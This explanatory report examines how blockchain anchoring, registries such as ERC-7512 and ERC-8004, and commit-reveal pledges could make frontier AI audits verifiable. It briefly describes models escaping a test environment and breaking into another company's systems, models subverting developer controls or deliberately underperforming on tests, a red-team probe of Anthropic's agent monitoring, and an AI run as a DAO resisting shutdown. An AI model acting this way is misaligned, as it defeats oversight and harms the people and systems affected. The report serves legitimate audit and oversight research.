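# Public blockchains and smart contracts for verifying AI safety claims and audits

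## What an AI audit asks people to trust, and what a blockchain record can show

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety claims, which are statements about a model's safety that are specific enough for somebody to check. For example, a company might report that its model scored low on a test of hacking skill, or that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a model or its developer and writes a report. Most people who rely on these claims and reports, such as customers, insurers and regulators, cannot see the tests behind them. Some researchers and engineers therefore propose recording safety claims, audit results and auditors' pledges on public blockchains, the kind of shared ledger that underlies Bitcoin and Ethereum. They also propose letting programs on those ledgers select, pay or penalise auditors.

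Whether that would help depends on what people currently have to take on trust. An audit requires trust at several separate points, and a blockchain is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

### From the claim to the report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, gives the fullest description of how such an audit could work. It defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit co-founded by Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI.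 Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI wants to shape standards and does not intend to become an audit firm.

An audit starts from a claim. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will check four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

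Next the two sides sign a contract on what the auditor may examine, for how long, and what it may publish. Developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these terms case by case and keep them confidential, according to Brundage and colleagues. The auditor then runs its tests, reads documents and may interview staff. It drafts a report, the company points out factual errors and asks for redactions, and some version is published. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the report state its scope (including whatever the auditor left out, and why), the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The company's board would receive the full text, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's word that it is fair.

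An audit's value depends heavily on the auditor's access, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. It gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Who audits, and for how long | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One organisation or small team; weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000–600,000 |
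| 2, moderate | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors; months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, incident records, staff | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several accredited auditors; years | All models and training data; any process or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
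| 4, very high | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement; continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | No unknown evasion technique or flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The January paper rated the best existing practice at level 1 and described level 4 as infeasible. Practice has changed since then, mostly because auditors have begun working in developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating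 how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though they could not query the model involved.

Longer engagements followed. Anthropic joined a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors, and weeks later, in October, it began giving METR employee-like access, with METR publishing its own results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. NPR found the OpenAI pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new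 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### Six trust problems

Even a deep audit can mislead, in at least six ways, the people who read about it. Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't fix the others.

Somebody may alter the audit report after it is published. The report is normally a file on the auditor's or the developer's website, and whoever runs the site can replace it. If someone changes a score or softens a criticism, readers will notice only if one of them kept the old copy.

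Unfavourable audit results may never be published. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. Yet both companies sought significant control over publication in the talks that followed, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies said they were worried about trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but the same information often bears on how risky a model is. The terms that Apollo Research accepted from OpenAI are one possible compromise. OpenAI may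 ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the point or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

The model that people use may differ from the model that the auditor examined. Developers update models constantly, and a finding about one version is weak evidence about the next. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that each new version needs a fresh review. Even the same trained model can behave quite differently once its developer changes its standing instructions, its input and output filters, or the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues also note that evaluators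 sometimes encounter providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model, without telling anyone, when their servers are overloaded.

Auditors also depend on their clients. A developer that picks the auditor, pays it and controls its access to future models has considerable leverage even without making a threat. The standard warning from financial auditing is Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Perhaps a few hundred people work full time on frontier AI safety evaluation, so ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage discloses that five AI companies have offered his institute free use of their models. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and remarks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like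 contract work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Test questions can leak to the developer, and a model trained on them will score well whether or not it has become any safer. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an auditor who tests a model through the developer's interface sends every question to the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on this material without consent, and report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on it.

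Finally, an honest, independent and well-informed auditor can still be wrong. A test that finds no dangerous behaviour shows only that these testers did not find any in the time they had. Assessments rarely last more than a few weeks, the results of open-ended attacks depend on the attackers' skill, and a model may deliberately underperform. In their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science. This is arguably the most serious of the six problems, since better contracts do not address it.

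### The parts of a blockchain record

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The best general method would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

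A *digital signature* ties a file to a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Software combines this key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature proves that someone who held the private key signed this exact file, but not who that person was, so readers need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to which auditor.

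A *blockchain* is a list of records kept by many computers that agree on each addition, so that no single one can rewrite it. Records are added in batches, called blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it, so changing an old record would break every later link. On a public blockchain, anyone may read, write and help keep the record. On a permissioned blockchain, only admitted members keep it. A group of AI developers and regulators could run one. This arrangement is cheaper and makes confidentiality easier, but readers must trust the members not to collude to change past records. Rewriting a large public chain would require controlling a large share of the computing power or money that secures it.

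Writing to a public blockchain requires a *transaction fee*, which rises with the amount of data and with demand from other users. Storing a long report on the blockchain itself, or on-chain, would be expensive, and its authors might not want it public. The usual solution, called *anchoring*, is to keep the report off-chain and write only its hash to the ledger. Anyone with the report can then check that it existed by the time the hash was recorded and has not changed since.

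A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that holds funds or records and follows fixed rules. For instance, it could hold an auditor's fee and release it as soon as the auditor anchors a report. The program can check that a hash has arrived, because the hash is on the blockchain, but not whether the report is any good. Facts about the outside world must come from an *oracle*, which can be a person, a vote or a device. Many designs also require participants to put up a *stake*, a deposit locked in the contract. *Slashing* is the partial or total loss of that deposit for a fault under the contract's rules.

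### An anchored report, one year on

Suppose an auditor finishes a report on 1 March. The auditor then does four things:

1. It saves the final file and computes the file's hash.
2. It signs that hash with its private key.
3. It sends the hash and the signature to a public blockchain and pays the fee. Within minutes both sit in a block with a date of 1 March.
4. It publishes the report, along with the location of the blockchain entry.

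A year later, a reader downloads the report and computes its hash. The hash matches the one in the blockchain entry, so her copy is identical to the March file. She checks the signature against the auditor's public key, which confirms that whoever held that key approved the text. The block's date shows that the text existed by 1 March. She can do all this without help from the auditor or the developer, provided that the file is still available somewhere and she already knows the right public key.

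If the developer edits the report, the signature alone exposes the change, because the developer cannot sign the new version. The auditor, however, could edit the report, sign it again and put the old date on the cover. Only the blockchain entry from March would reveal this, because the edited file would no longer match it. The blockchain therefore mainly adds protection against later changes by the auditor, who may well be under pressure from a client.

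An auditor could anchor a harsh version and a mild one on the same day and later point readers to the mild one, so anchoring works better when all of an auditor's entries go into one agreed list. A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, since re-saving a PDF can change its hash. Nobody can recover a lost report from its hash. If a document is very short, an outsider may be able to guess its contents. For example, if it contains only "pass" or "fail", they can hash both words and see which one matches, so the auditor should add a long random string before hashing it. If a report has to be redacted, the auditor can anchor the full text and the public text separately. A regulator that obtains the full text years later can then confirm that nobody has rewritten it.

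The larger gaps concern the report's content. In a sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for a level 1 audit, the auditor found no evidence in a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An anchor would preserve that sentence, but it would not show whether the tests were good, whether the auditor had agreed to leave out a worse result, or whether the company had switched to another model in April.

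### How far anchoring reaches

Anchoring directly addresses only one of the six problems, later alteration. Someone can still change a file, but any reader can detect the change. It is less clear how much this helps in practice, because the 2026 audit disputes described above were about access, redaction and money, not about reports that had changed after publication.

If an auditor anchors its test plan and a publication date before starting work, anyone can see when the date passes without a report, which anchoring only a finished report would not show. Readers can also compare the results with the plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering audit plans in advance, as scientists do with studies, and their proposal doesn't require a blockchain. A smart contract could add a penalty by holding a deposit that the developer loses if no report arrives in time. The developer must still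 agree to register the audit, and a report whose hash arrives on time may have had its useful content redacted.

An anchor alone also cannot establish which model is deployed. The auditor can include in its report a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds the weights can then check them against it. Customers only send questions to the company's servers and receive answers, so they cannot tell which weights were used. Two tools could let them check. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, about which software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Either would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions, which can change a system's behaviour without changing the weights. Statistical checks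 need fewer resources. Level 2 auditors would compare patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models, which again does not require a blockchain.

An anchored hash by itself does not make an auditor less dependent on the client. A smart contract could help a little by holding the fee and paying it out whatever the report concludes, or by picking the auditor at random from a pool so that the client cannot shop around. Both would improve on current practice. But the developer still decides who gets access, and an auditor who hopes for other work from the same company will know that, even if this fee is guaranteed.

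An auditor can record a hash of its question set on a blockchain before testing, which proves that it did not change the questions after seeing the answers, but the hash cannot show who else has read them. Keeping the questions from the developer, and the model from the auditor, requires a sealed environment such as a secure enclave. By January 2026, OpenMined, which makes software for such evaluations, had tested this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in production, as Brundage and colleagues note.

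A blockchain stores an auditor's mistaken report exactly as it stores a sound one. Stake and slashing, in which auditors put down a deposit and lose it if their report is bad, might make them more careful. But the contract can take the deposit only after an oracle confirms that the report was bad, and whoever acts as the oracle needs much the same expertise and access as the auditor and can be wrong in the same ways.

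## Registries on Ethereum: AI provenance records, ERC-7512 and ERC-8004

An auditor who anchors reports one by one can still choose which entry to show people. Many blockchain designs therefore use a *registry*, a smart contract that keeps all entries of one kind in a public list with a fixed format. Three proposals for Ethereum are especially relevant to AI safety audits: a 2020 registry for the history of datasets and models, a 2023 format for audits of smart contracts, and a set of registries for AI agents that went live in January 2026. Their designers had other uses in mind but encountered many of the problems that a registry of AI audits would face.

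### A family tree for datasets and models

AI models often combine the work of several organisations that can't easily check what the others did. A hospital might collect the data, a second organisation label it and a third train the model. *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) describes an Ethereum registry designed for this situation. It records datasets, models and "operations", meaning any program that processes data or trains a model. Each asset's entry can list other assets as its parents. A model's parents might be a training program and a labelled dataset, and that dataset's parents might be the raw recordings and an anonymisation program. Anyone can follow these links from a finished model back to its raw data.

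To register an asset, the owner sends the contract the file's hash (which becomes the asset's identifier), a download address, a description and the identifiers of any parent assets. The contract lists the sender as the asset's maintainer, and only the maintainer can transfer the asset or grant access to it.

An Ethereum contract can save information in its *state*, which it can read and change later, or in *logs*, which are cheaper but which only software outside the blockchain can read. Lüthi and colleagues chose logs for the provenance records. People can use software to search these logs and rebuild the family tree, but the logs are poorly suited to automatic enforcement. For example, a contract that should pay out only after someone has registered an audit could not look for that audit in the logs.

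Everything on a public blockchain is visible, so confidential files need separate treatment:

1. The owner computes the file's hash, encrypts the file and puts the encrypted copy on ordinary storage.
2. Someone who wants the file creates a pair of keys and sends a request, with the public key, through the contract.
3. If the owner agrees, they encrypt the file's key with the requester's public key and post the result on the blockchain.
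4. The requester, who alone has the matching private key, recovers the file's key and opens the file.

A developer could share a full audit report with regulators in this way, and the logs would show which accounts had received the key. According to the paper, a recipient could still pass the key on, but the owner could use the logs to narrow down who had shared it. The descriptions of the assets remain public.

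Lüthi and colleagues modelled a project at the Technical University of Munich that trained AI to recognise the stages of a surgical operation. They put the cost at about 15 cents for each registration or access request, and less than $3 for the whole history. But at the prices the paper gives (ether at $210, and a billionth of an ether per unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work), a typical registration should cost about 1.6 cents, so one of the numbers is off by a factor of ten. The cost is small either way, although Ethereum's fees vary a lot. The researchers ran the contract only on a local test network. Ethereum's limit on transaction size also capped each asset at around 1,200 parent assets, which is enough for tracking whole datasets but far too few for individual patients' records.

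The bigger limitation for safety is that the contract does not check whether a model's provenance record is true. A developer that trained a model on leaked test questions can leave that dataset out of the record. An auditor usually can't expose the omission by repeating the training, because training involves randomness and a second run would produce a model with a different hash.

### The argument for permanent records

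Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, make a more general case for putting AI records on a blockchain. All three worked at Algovera, which uses blockchains to fund AI projects. They argue that recording retraining, code changes and database updates on a blockchain may make an AI system easier for outsiders to audit than one built in private. They also suggest a permanent public record of AI accidents and mistakes, and point to aviation, where sharing such data has helped improve safety.

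The paper makes this argument in one paragraph and does not test it. The argument's main weakness is that a ledger protects only the records that somebody makes. Aviation authorities can require airlines to report accidents, whereas a blockchain would preserve a company's report but give the company no reason to file one.

Most of the paper is about a more ambitious idea, using DAOs (groups whose votes and funds are run by smart contracts) to govern AI development, and the risks it acknowledges come mainly from this idea. A coordinated group could buy enough voting tokens to take over a DAO and its treasury, and one person can pose as many voters by opening many accounts. If members have to vote on whether to pursue a dangerous technique, they must all learn about it, and any of them could leak it. An AI system that ran as a DAO without any humans could earn money, buy computing power and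 be very difficult to shut down. Clifton and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might be just as difficult to shut down on ordinary servers.

A registry that stores only hashes largely avoids leaks. Vote buying remains a concern for any registry that decides by vote which auditors to accept.

### ERC-7512: an audit summary that a contract can read

An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) is a proposed common format or set of functions that lets programs by different developers work together. Meissner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ERC-7512*, proposed one for audits of smart contracts. In these audits, a security company reads a contract's code and looks for mistakes that a thief could exploit. The result is normally a PDF, which another contract cannot interpret. ERC-7512 adds a short summary with these fields:

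- the auditor's name, a link to more information, and the people who did the work;
- the audited contract, given by its blockchain and its address there;
- the date of the original report;
- the technical standards that the contract fully implements, given as a list of ERC numbers, which may be empty;
- the hash of the report, and a link to it;
- the auditor's signature, its type and the date of signing.

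The proposal's example is a *bridge*, a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another. A faulty token contract could let someone create tokens with nothing behind them, so the bridge should accept only tokens whose contracts have been audited. The bridge's operator gives its contract a list of auditors' public keys. When a token's owner submits a signed audit summary, the bridge's contract identifies the key that made the signature and checks whether it is on the list. It can then read which contract the auditor examined and which standards the auditor confirmed. It also checks directly whether the token supports the standard that the bridge needs. Meissner and colleagues still advise that a person approve each token before the bridge starts to move it.

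Most of the seven authors worked for companies that audit smart contracts, which had a commercial reason to want the format. Ackee Blockchain's *Why We Need to Start Using ERC-7512* (2023) describes a common sequence in which a project passes an audit, puts the auditor's logo on its website, then changes the code but keeps the logo. When thieves rob the new version, users blame the auditor. By Ackee's count, 92 of 157 projects on a well-known list of hacks had lost money through code that was unaudited or outside the audit's scope. The figure combines projects that never had an audit with those whose audit didn't cover the exploited code, so it doesn't show how many users a signed summary would have warned. AI developers could mislead people in the same way by citing an audit of last year's model when promoting this year's.

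An ERC-7512 summary deliberately leaves out the audit's findings, because auditors do not agree on how to grade them. The proposal states that nobody should treat a summary as an attestation that the contract is secure. In the forum thread *ERC-7512*, the owner of an auditing company argued that leaving out the findings makes the format misleading. If two auditors find nothing and a third finds a critical flaw, he argued, the third report matters most, yet the format records only that the audits took place. He also wanted auditors to be able to withdraw a summary if someone later discovers a flaw. The designers answered that they were defining a format that others could use to build registries with findings and further rules, and that leaving out severity grades kept the first version simple.

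Another participant doubted that the idea was worthwhile, arguing that a project pays for its audit, sets the scope and uses the result to improve its code, so publishing the audit on a blockchain may suggest to the public an assurance that the auditor never gave. A supporter replied that projects already advertise their audits, and that a signed link to particular code is better than a logo. That reply seems right but limited, and the critic's point applies even more to AI, where contracts may restrict both what the auditor sees and what it publishes.

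Naming the audited contract by its address is also a technical weakness, because many projects can replace the code that runs behind an address. Later in the *ERC-7512* thread, participants proposed that auditors sign the hash of the deployed code instead. Any contract on Ethereum can look up this hash, so the check would be automatic. One signature would cover all identical copies of the code, and the auditor could revoke its approval of all of them at once. However, the hash does not cover a contract's stored settings. Some contracts only forward each request to a second contract, whose address is stored as a setting, so their owner can switch to new code without changing the first contract's hash. A hash of an AI model's weights has a similar gap, because it does not cover the instructions and filters used with the model.

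ERC-7512 is still a draft and has no official reference implementation. Auditors would have to change how they work to adopt it. One participant in the discussion had rarely seen auditors sign their reports or track the addresses where clients later deployed the code.

### ERC-8004: identities, ratings and checks for AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, and they may hire or pay other agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries intended to let an agent judge an unfamiliar agent from another organisation before relying on it. De Rossi came from the wallet company MetaMask, Crapis from the Ethereum Foundation and Ellis from Google.

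The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's name and description, the addresses where others can reach it, and the methods it supports for establishing trust. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell. Since ratings attach to the agent's number, a buyer also acquires the agent's reputation.

The *Reputation Registry* collects ratings from clients. Early drafts required clients to get an agent's authorisation before rating it, and a later draft limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the version now in use, any account except those of the agent's owner and operators may submit almost any number, with labels of its choice.

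The *Validation Registry* is the closest to an audit. A revision of the proposal from autumn 2025, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, specifies the data in detail:

| Step | Who may send it | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent's owner or operator | The validator's address; the agent's number; a link to the material for the check, including the inputs and outputs; the hash of that material |
| Response | Only the validator named in the request | The hash from the request; a result from 0 to 100; optionally, a link to evidence, the hash of the evidence and a label |

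The contract stores the result, the label and the time of the last update in its state. The first draft put the result only in the logs. Several developers objected that other contracts could not act on it there, for instance by releasing a payment after a successful check, and the revision fixed this.

A validator can be one trusted company, a committee, a service that puts up a stake, or a contract that verifies a cryptographic proof. ERC-8004 leaves any payment or penalty to whoever builds the validation service. It also lets a validator respond to the same request more than once, so an auditor who discovers a mistake could lower the result while the original remains in the logs.

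Under ERC-8004, a request stays visible even if the validator never answers, which is useful for AI audits in much the same way as anchoring a test plan in advance. However, the standard doesn't require anyone to file a request before an audit. An agent's owner chooses the validator and could get an opinion privately before deciding whether to file anything, so the developer keeps much the same control over auditors as before.

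### What people have used it for

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry on Ethereum and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations, but very few corresponded to working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. Some entries are empty because companies reserve identities in bulk to hand out to users. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. Registrations have continued to grow. ASPERN, a site that tracks automated finance, has counted 941,317, of which 22% have a readable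 registration file.

The Validation Registry, the part of ERC-8004 most relevant to safety audits, has been much slower to launch than the other two registries and had no record of real use by mid-2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a developer reference last updated in April, listed it as running only on test networks while a working group settled how to handle attestations from secure enclaves. Xiong and colleagues found no copy on the main networks by mid-May. When 0G Labs (2026) described its deployment in July, it had installed only the identity and reputation contracts, and the standard was still a draft.

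In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer described a validator called AgentChain on a test network. A worker puts up a deposit and returns the result of a computation, and anyone can dispute the result within 24 hours. The two sides then narrow their disagreement down to a single step, which a contract checks, and the loser forfeits the deposit. This is a good way to establish whether a program ran correctly, but it would not help much with whether a model is safe, because a dispute about safety doesn't come down to one step that a contract can repeat.

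Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a further proposal from other developers, would record five kinds of security check on an agent and combine them into a risk score from 0 to 100. Two more draft standards for agents joined Ethereum's repository in October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026).

### An entry for an AI safety audit

Suppose the auditor who anchored a report on 1 March had tested the model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An insurer wants a smart contract that activates a policy only if the developer has a suitable audit. The registry entry would need roughly these parts.

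| Part of the entry | What the insurer's contract can check | What it must accept on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's signature | The signature matches a key on the insurer's list | The key belongs to that auditor, and nobody has stolen it |
| Hash of the report, with a link | A hash submitted later equals the recorded one | The link works, and the report is sound |
| Date of issue (1 March) | The entry was on the blockchain by a certain time, and the stated date is no later | The auditor did the work when it says it did |
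| Expiry date (1 September) | Whether the date has passed | Six months is a reasonable period |
| Hash of the model's weights | Two entries give the same hash | The auditor tested these weights, and customers use them |
| Hash of the standing instructions, filters and tool settings | Two entries give the same hash | These settings are complete and still in use |
| Hash of the safety claim | The developer and the auditor signed the same text | The tests address the claim |
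| Level of access (level 1, three weeks) | The stated level meets the insurer's minimum | The auditor really had this access |
| Conclusion | The code for the result is one that the insurer accepts | The conclusion is correct |
| Payments and other ties | A fee passed through a particular contract | No other payments or ties exist |
| Status (current or withdrawn) | The auditor's key made the latest change | The auditor withdraws reports when it should |

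The contract can verify the signature, compare hashes and apply deadlines on its own, but a reader still has to hash the report, as with any anchored document.

The rows about the model show why ERC-7512 cannot be applied directly to AI. A smart contract that relies on an audit can look up the audited contract's code because both are on the same blockchain. A commercial AI model runs on a company's servers, so if the developer replaces it in April, news of the change reaches the insurer's contract only through a person's report or an attestation from a secure enclave.

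Neither standard has fields for everything in the table. ERC-7512 has no field for a conclusion or an expiry date. Under ERC-8004, the developer could register the model as an agent and file a request with the hash of the test plan, and the auditor could respond with the hash of its report. Most of the remaining parts would go into the off-chain evidence file, where the insurer's contract couldn't read them. The auditor would also have to choose a number from 0 to 100. A score of 100 for "no evidence in three weeks" would look as if the auditor had found the model safe, so it would be safer to let the number mean only that the auditor had delivered a report.

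Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Xiong and colleagues found that a typical rating on Ethereum cost 5.5 cents in transaction fees. An audit entry would contain more data, but even a fee a hundred times higher would be only $5.50, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic frontier audit costs $300,000 or more.

### Fake auditors in an open registry

Anyone can sign an ERC-7512 summary or register under ERC-8004, so a dishonest developer could invent an auditing company with a respectable name and have it approve every model. According to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), any registry entry is weak evidence if it costs little to create. The paper found two patterns of inflated registration in ERC-8004: many accounts that each register one agent, and a few accounts that each register dozens. Limiting registrations per account would stop the second pattern but not the first.

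An owner who wants to praise their own agent in ERC-8004 needs only a new account. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged groups that shared a source. These groups included 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding isn't proof of fraud, since strangers can receive their first coins from the same place, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. Removing the flagged groups' ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent.

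A single rating can move an agent's score to almost any value, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. The typical fee for a rating on Base was about a quarter of a cent.

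False names are another problem. The first draft of ERC-8004 allowed one agent per web domain but did not check who owned the domain. A participant in the ERC-8004 discussion pointed out that a stranger could claim the forum's own domain and lock out its real owner. ERC-8004 later dropped the rule, but an impostor can still copy a well-known auditor's name into a registration file. ERC-7512 suggests that auditors publish their public keys on their websites. This is sensible, but readers then have to rely on an ordinary website, not the blockchain, to know which key belongs to the auditor.

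The designers' main reply to the objection is that readers should ignore reviewers they don't know. Earlier in the *ERC-8004* thread, they wrote that people would combine many entries, filtering or weighting them by issuer, rather than decide whom to trust from a single one. They expected specialised services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services had yet to emerge, and that filtering by label did not help much because people used the same label for different scales. ERC-7512 is simpler. Each user of the format decides which auditors' keys to accept, so a fake auditor has no effect however many summaries it signs.

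Some developers wanted the registry itself to make fraud expensive. One proposed that agents lock up money to vouch for each other. The reply was that communities would want different rules, so staking should be an optional layer. Another developer suggested a registry of incidents, where anyone who reports a failure puts up a bond, the accused can match it, and the winner of the dispute takes both. This would have made something like Clifton and colleagues' accident record available to other contracts. An early implementation charged a registration fee of 0.005 ether, but its developers agreed to drop it after a critic noted that this could be a trivial sum or a large one, depending on the market. SIGIL, a later design for checking agents' add-on skills, requires auditors to risk a deposit.

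For frontier AI, a list of accepted auditors seems the most practical answer. The list would be short because few organisations can do the work, and new auditors could apply to join. But whoever keeps the list has considerable power. Trustblock, which built a registry for smart contract audits, approves auditors' accounts itself. It would prefer to let a vote add and remove them, but that brings back the risk of purchased votes. If a regulator keeps the list, that risk disappears, but readers then have to trust the regulator, and they could get the same list from its website without a blockchain.

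## Pledges made in advance: published hashes, escrowed models and bonds

A list of accepted auditors limits who may make an entry in a registry, but it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what counts as a pass. A developer can still see a bad test result and decide it was acceptable, and an auditor can quietly change its grading rules. Either can make this much harder by committing to its standards before the results exist.

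### Commit and reveal

The usual method is *commit-and-reveal*. The developer writes a document, picks a long random number, known as a *nonce*, and publishes only

*c* = H(nonce, document)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Later it publishes the nonce and the document, and anyone can recompute *c*. The hash prevents the developer from substituting another document, and until the reveal nobody can work out the document from *c*.

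Suppose an auditor plans to give a new model 100 hacking tasks in February and report on 1 March.

1. On 1 February the developer writes, "We will release this model only if it solves at most 20 of the 100 tasks", and adds the hash of the model's weights.
2. It generates a 256-bit nonce, computes *c* and sends *c* to a public blockchain.
3. The auditor runs the tests, and the model solves 27 tasks.
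4. On 1 March the developer publishes its document and the nonce. Everyone can now see that the limit was 20, so the developer must hold the model back or openly break its pledge.

Without the nonce, outsiders could guess a short document from its hash, such as a report that contains only "pass" or "fail". Here they would have only 101 possible limits to try, from 0 to 100. The nonce means they would also have to guess a random number with 2^256 possible values.

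The nonce must be new each time. CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025), from a security review of a game contract, describes how a player who repeats both a move and its nonce produces the same hash, so an opponent who remembers the earlier game knows the move. The hash function must also be strong. In Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, a programming exercise, the reader "predicts" a baseball season by publishing a hash, waiting for the results, and then building a document that contains them and matches the hash. This works only with hash functions much weaker than SHA-256.

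*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes tests of dangerous knowledge in which experts publish their questions but only hashes of the answers. A developer can then check its model's answer without being shown the correct one. Developers must be able to compute the hashes themselves, so the experts hash each answer together with its question instead of a secret nonce. They also use a deliberately slow hash function, which hinders guessing but doesn't prevent it.

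A release threshold is seldom worth hiding. Publishing it in plain words commits the developer just as firmly, and lets outsiders object before the tests that 20 is too high. Secrecy makes more sense for test questions or the details of an unfixed security flaw.

### Proving the date

A hash fixes the text of a pledge, but evidence of its date has to come from elsewhere. Two recent AI papers acknowledge that they lack this evidence. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) hashed its study plan but recorded the time only in the researchers' own private repository. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) hashed its plan without depositing it with an outside registry. Readers can check both plans against their hashes, but they have to take the researchers' word that the plans came before the studies.

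Either a blockchain or an independent timestamping service would solve this. PRML, a small open format for AI evaluations, uses a timestamping service. According to its author's funding appeal, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the evaluator puts nine fields into a file before the run, hashes it, and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The evaluator can also enter the hash in a transparency log. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an adapter for Inspect, the evaluation software that the UK AI Security Institute uses. PRML is still largely one person's work. Its author says in *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* that he wrote all four implementations and wants an outsider to try to break them.

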